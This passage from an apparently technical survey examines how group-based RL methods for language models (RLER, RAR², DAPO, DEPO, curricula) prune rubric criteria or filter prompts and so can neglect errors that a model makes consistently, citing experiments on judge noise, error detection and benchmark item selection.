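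The evidence for RLER's own rule is weaker outside DR Tulu. Ong and colleagues compared it with fixed rubrics on four tasks, and the scores differed by less than a point on each. Tian and colleagues trained a small model to write video scripts and got an average of 71.98 with fixed rubrics, 70.37 with an adapted version of RLER and 75.80 with RARE. We would expect this order if deleting failed criteria does damage. But RARE also keeps every contested criterion, and its best version writes replacements that target observed flaws, so we can't attribute the gap to the failed criteria alone. Both teams were also testing RLER against their own methods.

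In SERPO, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with its own criteria rose from 32.30 to 49.83 on HealthBench. When Wang and colleagues trained it with the official rubric, written by physicians, it reached 56.14. Part of the gap may come from requirements that are missing from the model's criteria because comparing its answers would not reveal them. But the official rubric was also paired with a stronger judge, which may account for much of the difference.

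### When the spread comes from the judge

All of these rules assume that a difference in scores reflects a difference between answers. It may instead come from the judge, which can give different verdicts on the same answer. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, separate the two sources. Let *q* be the probability that the judge passes a particular answer on a particular criterion. The variance of a single verdict *v* across the group is then

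$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first term measures real differences between answers, as the judge sees them, and the second measures the judge's inconsistency. With one verdict per answer, we can measure only their sum, as two hypothetical criteria show.

| Criterion | Judge's chance of passing an answer | Real differences | Judge noise | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
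| States the dose | 0.95 for four answers, 0.05 for the other four | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| So vague that the judge guesses | 0.50 for all eight | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

RLER would rank both highly. RAR² has the judge repeat each verdict five times. With *m* verdicts per answer, the reliability of the average verdict is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]/m}$$

Test theorists call this reliability. With five verdicts, it is about 0.96 for the dose criterion and zero for the vague one. Groups are too small for a direct estimate, so RAR² fits a statistical model and calculates the probability that ρ is at least one half. If that probability is below a set threshold, RAR² ignores the criterion for that group.

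Noise was common, with more than 40 per cent of the criteria unstable during training on HealthBench. Filtering them out raised the average score on five test sets from 30.62 to 33.71 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 43.85 to 47.51 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The unfiltered method also averaged repeated verdicts, so the extra verdicts alone do not explain the gain. POW3R, a method that favours criteria with contrast but does not check their stability, scored about halfway between the filtered and unfiltered methods for both models. In these tests, checking that the contrast was real therefore added about as much as favouring contrast did.

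The distinction matters especially for rare successes. Suppose all eight answers omit the warning, and the judge wrongly passes such an answer 5 per cent of the time. If the judge gives one verdict per answer, there is a 34 per cent chance that it passes at least one. GRPO would then reinforce an answer for a warning it does not contain. A rule that protects every criterion with a single pass from being dropped would protect many criteria whose only pass is a judging error.

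Repeated verdicts help when few answers pass a criterion. If one answer in sixteen passes all five times and the others never do, nearly all the variance comes from real differences between the answers. RAR² should then keep the criterion, whereas a ranking by spread would put it last. RAR² also chooses criteria separately for each group, so a criterion left out once can still be used later in training. It keeps criteria when there is too little evidence to judge them, and a developer can exempt those that must always count.

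A stable verdict can still be wrong. When Yin and colleagues made the judge always choose its most probable output, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15 per cent compared with careful, variable judging. Even a stable, accurate verdict may measure something the developer did not want to reward. Masters raised this objection to highly discriminating test questions.

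### Contradictory criteria

The clip about photons also shows that criteria can have a large spread and cancel each other out. The buffer already held two active criteria that rewarded answers for arguing that the clip was not humorous. On the second visit, the generator added word-for-word copies of both as negative criteria, although its instructions forbade such pairs. Every answer that earned a point on an original criterion then lost it on the copy.

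RLER could not detect the conflict, because a criterion and its copy have identical scores and so identical spreads. Four answers passed one of the original criteria and five passed the other, giving spreads of 0.50 and 0.48. The two originals and their contradictory copies took the top four places. After the three criteria that no answer met were deleted, only one other active criterion had any spread, and the buffer had room for five.

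Ong and colleagues calculated the advantages with and without the reversed copies.

| Answers | Advantage with the copies | Advantage without them |
|---|---|---|
| Three that met both original criteria | 0 | +1.11 |
| Two that half met a persistent criterion | +1.08 | −0.79 |
| One that met both, but also showed a penalised fault | −2.16 | −0.16 |
| One that met one of the two | 0 | −0.16 |
| One that met none | 0 | −1.42 |

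The three answers that argued for the correct label should have had the highest advantages but got none. Training instead favoured two answers that nearly met persistent criteria based on the false assumption that the clip was funny. Exempting criteria from pruning can save a neglected requirement, but here it kept criteria that were wrong.

This is a single case, but the rewards were also poor at identifying correct answers more generally. On a task about recognising a speaker's sentiment, only about 30 to 36 per cent of the variation in RLER's rewards separated correct from incorrect answers. Fixed rubrics did no better, so pruning was not the main cause. When the model's consensus was wrong but at least one answer in the group was right, RLER gave the correct answer the higher reward in 37 per cent of cases on the sentiment task and 49 per cent on the humour task. Ong and colleagues suggest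 that short answers leave fewer useful differences for criteria to capture than the long reports for which Shao and colleagues designed the method.

Guan and colleagues removed EvoRubric's validity check, so that only spread and agreement controlled the quality of criteria. Human annotators then found that 39 per cent of the criteria in the final memory were invalid, compared with 5 per cent with the check. Many contradicted the facts, and others demanded a particular style or length for no good reason. The model trained without the check scored 47.81 on LLMEval-Med, below its score of 49.25 before training.

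## When is the neglect temporary, and when is it permanent?

Other methods select whole prompts instead of tokens or criteria. If a method skips a prompt temporarily, the model may still learn from it later, but if the method removes the prompt from the training data permanently, the model can no longer learn from it directly, even once the model can answer it well.

### How DAPO discards and refills

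At every training step, DAPO's *dynamic sampling* generates groups of answers for more prompts than the step needs, discards every group whose rewards are all equal, and draws further prompts until the batch is full. A prompt whose group is discarded stays in the dataset and can come up again on a later pass.

Discarding these groups loses no training signal, and replacing them may help the prompts that the model fails, because training gets through the dataset faster. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,023 maths problems and filled each batch with 32 groups that each had differing rewards. Over 120 steps, the average problem came up 6.7 times. With 32 problems per step and no replacements, it would have come up 3.8 times.

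If answers are graded with a rubric, a prompt whose answers all omit the bleeding warning usually stays in the batch, because the answers differ on other criteria.

### What a prompt needs in order to return

When every answer in a group fails, the model can learn from that prompt later only if the prompt is still in the pool, training samples it again, and the model has some chance of passing by then. If that chance was zero at first, only learning from other sources, such as other prompts, can raise it.

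Suppose a model passes a prompt in 1 per cent of its answers, and each visit to the prompt samples eight answers. About 7.7 per cent of these groups are *mixed*, with at least one pass and one failure, so ten visits have a 55 per cent chance of producing at least one mixed group. But on the first visit, all eight answers fail 92 per cent of the time. If a filter then removes the prompt, the other nine visits never happen and the prompt produces no mixed group.

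The table gives the chance of at least one mixed group in ten visits, with and without such a filter.

| Pass rate | Prompt stays in the pool | Filter removes it after a unanimous first group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 55% | 8% |
| 0 for five visits, then 0.05 | 87% | 0 |
| 0 throughout | 0 | 0 |

The filter does the most damage in the middle row, where what the model learns from other prompts would have made the filtered-out prompt useful. Such changes do occur. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) cites a study of search agents in which about 20 per cent of queries went from equal to differing rewards during training, though some of these changes may have been due to chance in sampling.

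Ten visits is optimistic for a large dataset. Koyluoglu trained models for 250 steps on a pool of 37,970 maths problems. Each problem came up 0.03 to 0.21 times on average, depending on the batch size, so most never came up. In runs this short, a prompt that DAPO discards once is unlikely to come up again, even though it stays in the pool.

### Removing prompts for good

The simplest permanent filter runs once, before training. The untrained model answers every prompt several times, and the developer removes the prompts whose answers all score the same. In Koyluoglu's pool, Qwen3-1.7B failed 34 per cent of the problems in all eight attempts and solved 17 per cent in all eight, so this filter removed more than half of them. The one-time filter in Direct Reasoning Optimization is less strict and keeps about a tenth of the low-variation prompts.

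Eight answers to a problem are too few to base a permanent decision on. Chakma and colleagues labelled a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10 per cent of attempts, which with eight attempts means never. They estimated that two developers independently labelling the same problems would agree on only 63 per cent of those that either called hard. Raising this to 80 per cent would take about 40 answers per problem, and 90 per cent would take a projected 242. Of 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one training run, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 further attempts.

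Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, train on prompts for which at most half of the model's answers are correct. They permanently delete a prompt once more than 80 per cent of its answers are correct, which means seven or eight out of eight. Other prompts they skip can return. Deletion can be premature, since a model that fails a problem 30 per cent of the time still gets at least seven of eight answers right in a quarter of groups. But the rule should not affect prompts that the model always fails.

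As printed, the ReNCE algorithm deletes a prompt when all eight answers are equally wrong. It counts the answers that share the highest reward in the group, so all eight count and it treats the prompt as mastered. Zhang and Stratos describe the deleted prompts as easy, so they probably did not intend this, and their code may work differently.

MobileRL, a method for training agents that operate phones, removes tasks that the model keeps failing. According to Koyluoglu, it samples a task less often after two consecutive passes through the data with only zero rewards, and deletes it after three more. Of these rules, this is the most likely to make a consistent error permanent.

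### Skipping prompts before generating answers

DAPO generates answers that it then discards. Other methods try to predict which prompts will produce unanimous groups and skip those prompts. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng et al., 2025) introduced GRESO, which bases this prediction on each prompt's own history. As Koyluoglu describes it, the probability of skipping a prompt grows with the number of consecutive recent groups in which all rewards were equal. The prompt can still return, but it is sampled less often. If skipping reduces ten visits to three, a prompt with a pass rate of 1 per cent sees its chance of producing at least one mixed group fall from 55 to 21 per cent.

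In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a small language model alongside the main one to estimate each prompt's pass rate from its text. After 100 steps of warm-up, DEPO generates answers only for prompts with an estimated pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts outside this range would have produced mixed groups, with both right and wrong answers. At a true pass rate of 0.1, for example, 57 per cent of groups of eight are mixed.

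A prompt that DEPO skips stays in the pool, but the estimator learns only from prompts for which the main model generates answers. If the estimator wrongly rates a prompt as hopeless and DEPO skips it, that estimate can improve only through what the estimator learns from other prompts.

Koyluoglu's *Thompson-sampled curriculum* estimates the spread of whole classes of prompts. It works as follows.

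1. Before training, the untrained model answers each problem eight times. The method sorts the problems into nine bins, according to how many of the eight answers were correct.
2. For each bin, it keeps an estimate of the spread that the bin's problems currently produce, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
3. To choose a problem, it draws a random value from each bin's estimate, takes the bin with the highest value and picks a problem from it at random.
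4. The new answers update the estimate for that bin. The estimates for unused bins become more uncertain, which makes the method more likely to try them again.

This method never removes a problem, but over 500 steps, the bins of problems solved zero or eight times held 51 per cent of the pool and received 0.3 per cent of the draws. At eight problems per step, that is about 12 draws for some 19,500 problems.

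Sharing an estimate also makes the neglect of a single problem hard to reverse. The never-solved bin contains about 13,000 problems, so its estimate hardly changes if training on other problems brings one of them within the model's reach. In the maths experiments, problems also kept their original bins throughout training, so this problem would remain neglected with the others.

### Hard prompts that return but improve slowly

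Even a prompt that returns may teach the model little. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), Chen, He and Zhao identified hard prompts that occasionally produced correct answers during training but barely improved, and called them unlearnable. Chakma and colleagues tested whether these prompts barely improved only because they had too few mixed groups. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times with groups of eight and tracked the prompts using the published labels.

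| Published label | Prompts | Share of appearances discarded | Mixed groups per run | Rise in average reward per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 156 | 68.2% | 2.14 | 0.033 |
| Learnable | 159 | 53.2% | 3.13 | 0.110 |
| Easy | 586 | 21.3% | 5.26 | 0.367 |

The 156 "unlearnable" prompts did improve, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. Each of them had a mixed group in at least one of the five runs, while 2.5 per cent of the learnable prompts and 0.2 per cent of the easy ones never had one. Of the 156, 35 had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable prompt but still improved slowly.

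A shortage of mixed groups therefore can't be the whole explanation. GRPO also didn't give these prompts weaker updates when their groups were mixed. Dividing by the standard deviation, which favours rare successes, scaled their rewards up by 17 per cent more than those of easy prompts. Chen, He and Zhao found that updates from unlearnable prompts resembled each other less than updates from easy prompts did. Chakma and colleagues showed that this was partly because hard prompts supply fewer correct answers to estimate an update from. When they used the same number of correct answers for every prompt, the ratio between the two similarities fell from 2.3 to 1.5, so the slow learning remains partly unexplained.

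The pass rate on the 156 prompts rose by 12 to 13 percentage points between separate tests run before and after training, about three times the rise expected from the trend in rewards. The model may have improved quickly in the first few steps by learning from other prompts, before most of these 156 had come up.

These results offer only limited reassurance about consistent errors, because the "unlearnable" label excludes prompts that never earned a reward in the original training runs. The label therefore covers hard prompts that a model had already solved at least occasionally. Discarding unanimous groups did not permanently exclude these prompts, but the outcome could be much worse for prompts with a pass rate closer to zero.

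### Successes that disappear

A contested prompt can also become one that the model always fails. In *ROSS*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to one maths problem at each of five points in training. The model got 1 right at step 2, 3 at step 42, 2 at step 67, and none at steps 86 and 109. If the pass rate had stayed at 25 per cent, its average over the first three points, the chance of sixteen failures in a row would have been 1 per cent.

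*ROSS* does not attribute this loss to prompt filtering. It presents the problem as an illustration, which shows that such losses can happen but not how often. Most are probably partial. Of the 100 hardest training problems, the model had solved 98 at least once during training. A later version solved 97 of these within 32 attempts, but its single-attempt success rate averaged 37.7 per cent.

Any filter that removes prompts permanently can make such losses harder to repair. A filter applied at step 86 would have removed the problem while the model was failing it. A filter that removes mastered prompts stops testing a problem after the model succeeds, so it cannot detect whether the model later forgets how to solve it.

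### Computation against coverage

Koyluoglu compared several of these methods on Qwen3-1.7B, with two runs of 250 steps for each. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on 500 problems held out of training.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 40.2 | 64 |
| Filter once before training | 41.2 | 64 |
| Thompson-sampled curriculum | 42.3 | 64 |
| DAPO's dynamic sampling | 42.5 | 137 |

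The curriculum matched DAPO with fewer than half as many answers per step. However, the initial sorting took 303,760 answers, 19 times as many as the training run itself. The curriculum saves about 18,000 answers per run compared with DAPO, so a developer would need to reuse the sorted problems for about 17 runs to offset the sorting.

DEPO does not need an initial pass. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported average scores of 37.9 for GRPO, 39.4 for DEPO and 39.8 for DAPO, which combines dynamic sampling with other changes to GRPO. GRPO and DEPO took about 530 hours of GPU computation, while DAPO took 905. When they replaced only DAPO's dynamic sampling with DEPO's filter, the score was 40.3, also in about 530 hours.

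Discarding unanimous groups does not always improve accuracy. Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, trained a different 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without DAPO's filter. The average score over four mathematics benchmarks was 70.6 per cent with the filter and 71.2 per cent without it. Nearly all of the difference came from AIME problems, where the scores were 58.1 and 61.3 per cent. Training took about 72 hours with the filter and 48 without. This comparison covers only one small model, but it shows that the filter can lengthen training by half without improving accuracy.

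There is little evidence so far that selecting prompts reduces coverage on average. In Koyluoglu's ten comparisons, models trained with the curriculum solved 75.0 per cent of test problems at least once in sixteen attempts, against 75.5 per cent for models trained without it. The curriculum models were more reliable, solving 15.1 per cent of problems in all sixteen attempts, compared with 14.2 per cent. Both kinds of training led to success on about 36 of the 500 problems that the untrained model had never solved, and two runs of the same method differed by almost as many. Ordinary training taught the models so little about such problems that selection could not reduce this learning by much.

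Chakma and colleagues tested permanent removal directly. Average accuracy on 500 unseen problems was 31.4 per cent with all 1,023 problems, 31.2 per cent after they deleted 218 hard problems, and 31.0 per cent after they deleted 404 hard problems. Deleting 404 problems at random instead lowered it to 30.8 per cent. The experiment could not reliably detect differences below about 0.9 points, and losing a few important prompts would barely change average accuracy.

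Retrying every neglected prompt would take a lot of compute. Sampling eight answers for each of the 13,000 problems in Koyluoglu's never-solved bin would take 104,000 answers, more than six times as many as the whole 250-step run. Keeping those problems in the pool takes almost no compute if training rarely samples them. A developer could therefore keep them all and use the extra samples on prompts where a failure would do real harm, such as the one about the patient on warfarin, even if their past groups look unpromising.

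## How common are consistent errors, and can a model's own signals reveal them?

The more of a model's errors are consistent, the more it matters that this method leaves them out. Published counts range from most prompts in one training run to about one group of answers in 200 in another, largely because researchers count different things. Some count repeated wrong answers, some count unmet rubric criteria, and some count groups in which every answer gets a low score.

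### Wrong answers that repeat

Tan and colleagues tested nine models on science and trivia questions and counted self-consistent errors, in which all sixteen of a model's answers to a question share one wrong meaning. Five were Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four were Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

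The number of consistent errors can stay stable across models even if the models get different questions wrong. A larger model may learn the right answer to some questions but settle on a single wrong answer to others on which a smaller model would have guessed differently each time.

The count also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, while training runs often use 1.0. Suppose an answer depends on one token, and the model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. At a temperature of 1.0, fifteen samples will all be wrong 3.5 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which raises the wrong token's probability to 0.94 and the chance of fifteen wrong answers to 40 per cent. Some of these self-consistent errors would therefore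 be contested items in training. On the other hand, the count leaves out every question that a model gets wrong in several ways.

These models date from 2024. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested models from 2025 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with five answers to each. Ku concludes that when the 2025 models are wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer all five times. But in Ku's own results, taking the most common of the five answers corrected many of the errors, which suggests that this happens less often than Ku concludes.

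| Model | Wrong first answers | Corrected by majority vote | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 13 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 9 | 21 |

A majority vote cannot correct an error that appears in all five answers, so the last column is an upper limit on such errors. The limit is 1 to 2 per cent of the questions, but as much as 36 per cent of GPT-5's first-answer errors and 70 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. The strongest models of late 2026 may have quite different rates.

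### Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike

A user can switch the reasoning of Qwen3 models on or off without changing their parameters. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used this to isolate the effect of reasoning on errors. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered each problem in five maths, science and general-knowledge benchmarks eight times in each mode. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

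$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n_a* is the number that give answer *a*. For example, if five of eight wrong answers give one result, two give another and one gives a third, then *C* = (20 + 2)/56 ≈ 0.39.

Switching reasoning on raised the average of *C* in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. Part of the rise could come from a change in which problems the model gets wrong, since with reasoning on it solves more of them and its remaining errors fall on the harder ones. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. *C* still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

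The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent. Consistent errors can occur only on these problems, so their maximum possible share also fell. But the remaining wrong answers were more alike, which makes them harder to find by comparing answers.

### What a model's own signals reveal

Tan and colleagues tested several ways of detecting a model's errors from its own signals. Each detector scores how likely an answer is to be wrong. The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows averages over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

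| Detector | What it uses | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How much ten sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe from the other set | Internal activations, after training on the other set of questions | 0.75 | 0.89 |
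| Probe from the same set | Internal activations, after training on the same set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. Its failure on self-consistent errors follows almost from their definition. When all answers share one meaning, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can at best tie with the wrong one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. (The few values above 0.5 probably arose because the detector drew its own samples, which did not always agree.)

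The other detectors do not compare answers, so their results are more informative. A *probe* is a small network that learns to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. It did much better than chance on self-consistent errors, so the activations contain some information about these errors that the sampled answers do not. But a probe needs training answers already labeled right or wrong, and it did worse when those came from a different set of questions.

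A test that mixes both kinds of error can hide a detector's failure on one of them. If *s* is the share of errors that are self-consistent, and the right answers are the same in both tests, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = s\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} + (1-s)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

With the table's averages for semantic entropy, the combined value is 0.84 if 10 per cent of errors are self-consistent and 0.67 if half are. In Althoubi's experiments, entropy over the eight answers scored between 0.83 and 0.88 across eight models when all errors were counted together. A detector could achieve this good result while missing every self-consistent error, if such errors were a small minority.

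Althoubi also tested whether confidence signals lead to better decisions. Seven methods weighted the votes of the eight answers using signals such as token probability, answer length and hedging words. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5 per cent of the time. In a predictor that combined six signals for the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability on the final answer counted as evidence that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on.

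Agreement among a model's answers can be a poor guide to correctness on hard questions. Althoubi cites a result from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When more than 80 per cent of the model's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content, so it does not necessarily reflect a settled mistake about science.

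*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) studies a looser kind of consistency: how uniformly a model applies a medical concept across related prompts. Among models with similar benchmark scores, the more consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. But within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model was more prone to these mistakes. A developer might therefore use consistency to compare models, but not to find where a particular model makes these mistakes.

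### Adding a second model

To improve on the probe, Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the *verifier*, and trained another probe on the verifier's activations. The final error score is a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

They chose λ on a separate set of examples. This *cross-model probe* raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the training examples came from the other set of questions, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when they came from the same set. The method takes little compute because the verifier processes the answer only once and generates no text.

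Larger verifiers helped more. On the science questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own activations scored 0.825 on that model's self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised the score to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, so Qwen2.5-7B's activations added nothing. Much of the gain may come from the larger model being able to answer more of the questions, although the small Llama model must have contributed something else.

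Tan and colleagues chose this approach because different models rarely seemed to share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure comes from one pair of models, and Llama may still have been wrong on some of the remaining questions, giving a different wrong answer or several.

Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models share some of their confident errors. Four models all got the same six of 46 GPQA questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both usually chose it in most of their samples. These numbers are small, and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant. Even so, a second model's agreement does not prove that an answer is right.

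### Rubric criteria that no answer meets

A rubric can reveal smaller failures, such as a missing warning in an otherwise good answer. *CriPO* reports how often all eight answers to a prompt share such a failure during ordinary GRPO training. The models were two versions of Qwen3, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on medical and science prompts. Depending on the model, the subject and the stage of training, 70 to 92 per cent of the groups of eight had at least one criterion that no answer met. These groups averaged two to four such criteria.

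Training hardly reduced the share of affected groups. Across 400 steps, it stayed near 91 per cent for the smaller model on medicine and fell from 73.5 to 70.1 per cent for the larger model on science.

An overly strict judge could produce such counts, so the researchers had two further models judge the larger model's answers to 64 medical prompts.

| Judge | Groups with a criterion that no answer met | Average number of such criteria in those groups |
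|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (used in training) | 81% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 88% | 3.4 |

The result does not depend on one judge. But the judges could have reached similar totals while marking different criteria as failed, and even if they agreed completely, the criteria could still be unsound. A badly worded criterion can cause failures, just as children failed Linn's question about the rectangle because of how it labelled the corners.

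The models could meet many of the criteria they had missed once they were shown them. The researchers gave each model one of its answers with the missed criteria and asked for a revision. The best of four revisions met between 43 and 64 per cent of those criteria on average, depending on the model and subject. This does not prove that the model already knew the missing facts, because a criterion may state them, as in "Warns that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin".

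### Why another count finds almost none

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, seem to have found the opposite. In their method, RACE, one model (Qwen3-8B) alternates between learning to answer prompts and learning to write rubrics for them. In 24.5 per cent of 32,653 groups of eight answers, all eight got the same score. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5 per cent of these groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2 per cent, so groups with equally low scores made up about 0.5 per cent of the total. Chen and colleagues conclude that when rewards become equal, it is nearly always because every answer meets all the criteria.

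Most of the apparent conflict comes from what each study counts. *CriPO* counts single criteria, while RACE's judge reads the whole rubric and gives each answer one score, which can be high even if the answer misses a criterion. RACE's rubrics have about five criteria. Suppose these have equal weights, and all eight answers meet the same four but omit the bleeding warning. Each answer should then score about 0.8. *CriPO* would count a criterion that no answer met, but Chen and colleagues would put this group among those with high scores.

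Whether a rubric catches a consistent error also depends on who wrote it. In RACE, the model in training writes its own rubrics without seeing a reference answer. A model that always overlooks the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin is unlikely to write a criterion about it. RACE also rewards the model for rubrics that separate two of its earlier answers, so, as in EvoRubric, there is little incentive to add a requirement that both answers miss. The rubrics in *CriPO* came from outside the model in training, so they could include requirements that it would not have written.

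Other differences affect the counts in the same directions. *CriPO* first removed prompts on which a similar model already scored above 0.9, which makes unmet criteria more common among the remaining prompts. Chen and colleagues used general prompts and a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters, which may have overlooked omissions. In three quarters of all their groups, including those with unequal scores, every answer got at least 0.8. With so many differences, we can't tell how much each contributes.

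### Does training make errors more consistent?

Training may also create consistent errors by making a wrong answer more probable. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, measure this with the *confidence shift* of a wrong answer *y*:

$$c = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π is the current model and π_ref is the model before training. A positive *c* means the wrong answer has become more probable. During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a growing number of its wrong answers had a large positive *c*. These are called *overconfident errors*.

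An overconfident error in this sense need not be consistent. If a wrong answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, its shift is +2.3, but it still appears only once in a hundred samples. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.94, the shift is slightly negative, although nearly every sample contains the error. The measure also covers the full wording of an answer, so if training changes the model's style, *c* can rise even though the model reaches the same wrong result no more often than before.

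Their accuracy results are more directly relevant to consistent errors. The results give the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a problem is right, and subtracting this from 100 per cent gives the chance that all 32 are wrong. The table shows this for MATH-500, with all figures in per cent.

| Model | One attempt fails, before GRPO | One attempt fails, after GRPO | All 32 fail, before GRPO | All 32 fail, after GRPO |
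|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.0 | 26.6 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.8 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.9 | 47.1 | 15.2 | 20.7 |

GRPO reduced the overall error rate but increased the share of problems that the model failed on every attempt, by the equivalent of 10 to 28 of the 500 problems. But on the AIME 2025 competition, whose 30 problems are harder, the share that the model failed on all 32 attempts rose only for Llama and fell for both Qwen models.

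Xu, Sang and colleagues respond by multiplying the negative advantage of a wrong answer by 1 + log(1 + *e*^*c*), where *c* is the answer's shift. A shift of 2 gives about three times the usual penalty. With this change, the three models failed all 32 attempts on 5.7, 8.9 and 18.5 per cent of MATH-500 problems, all lower than with plain GRPO. The larger penalty may stop a contested problem from becoming one that the model always fails, but it has no effect once every answer fails, because the advantage it multiplies is then zero.

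With rubrics, training can also discourage something that the model rarely gets right. Suppose five answers about the painful knee give the dose, list the symptoms and use plain language. Another gives the warning in plain language but leaves out the dose and symptoms, and the last two meet only the plain-language criterion. The answer with the warning scores 0.50, below the average of 0.59, so its advantage is −0.44. Training then makes the only answer with the warning less likely. *CriPO* calls such a criterion *suppressed*. In medical training, 25 to 30 per cent of groups had at least one suppressed criterion, compared with 6 to 8 per cent in science. (The count also includes criteria met by at most half the answers, whose advantages add up to zero.)

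Training can also remove a useful warning sign, the model's refusal to answer. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared models on factual questions before and after reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, its version trained with reinforcement learning, left 81. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy rose from 27.5 to 34.6 per cent, and R1's confidence matched its accuracy better. After reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters left 103 questions unanswered, down from 1,136, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted both before and after fell from 12.5 to 10.0 per cent, and its confidence became less reliable. A version trained only on examples of reasoning left 102 unanswered, so supervised learning can remove as many refusals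 as reinforcement learning.

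## Do tests built from discriminating questions have the same blind spot?

An error that one model makes in every answer may still be revealed by testing other models on the same question, because some of them may answer it correctly. Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Large benchmarks are expensive to run, so several research teams use item response theory to find the items that separate models best and skip most of the others. This works well for ranking models but is riskier for showing that a model is safe, because a prompt that every model fails doesn't help rank them and so may be skipped.

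### How benchmark results become a short test

Researchers record results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, using 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. They fit the two-parameter model to this table, which gives every model an ability θ and every item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. They can then estimate a new model's ability from its answers to only some of the items. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discrimination.

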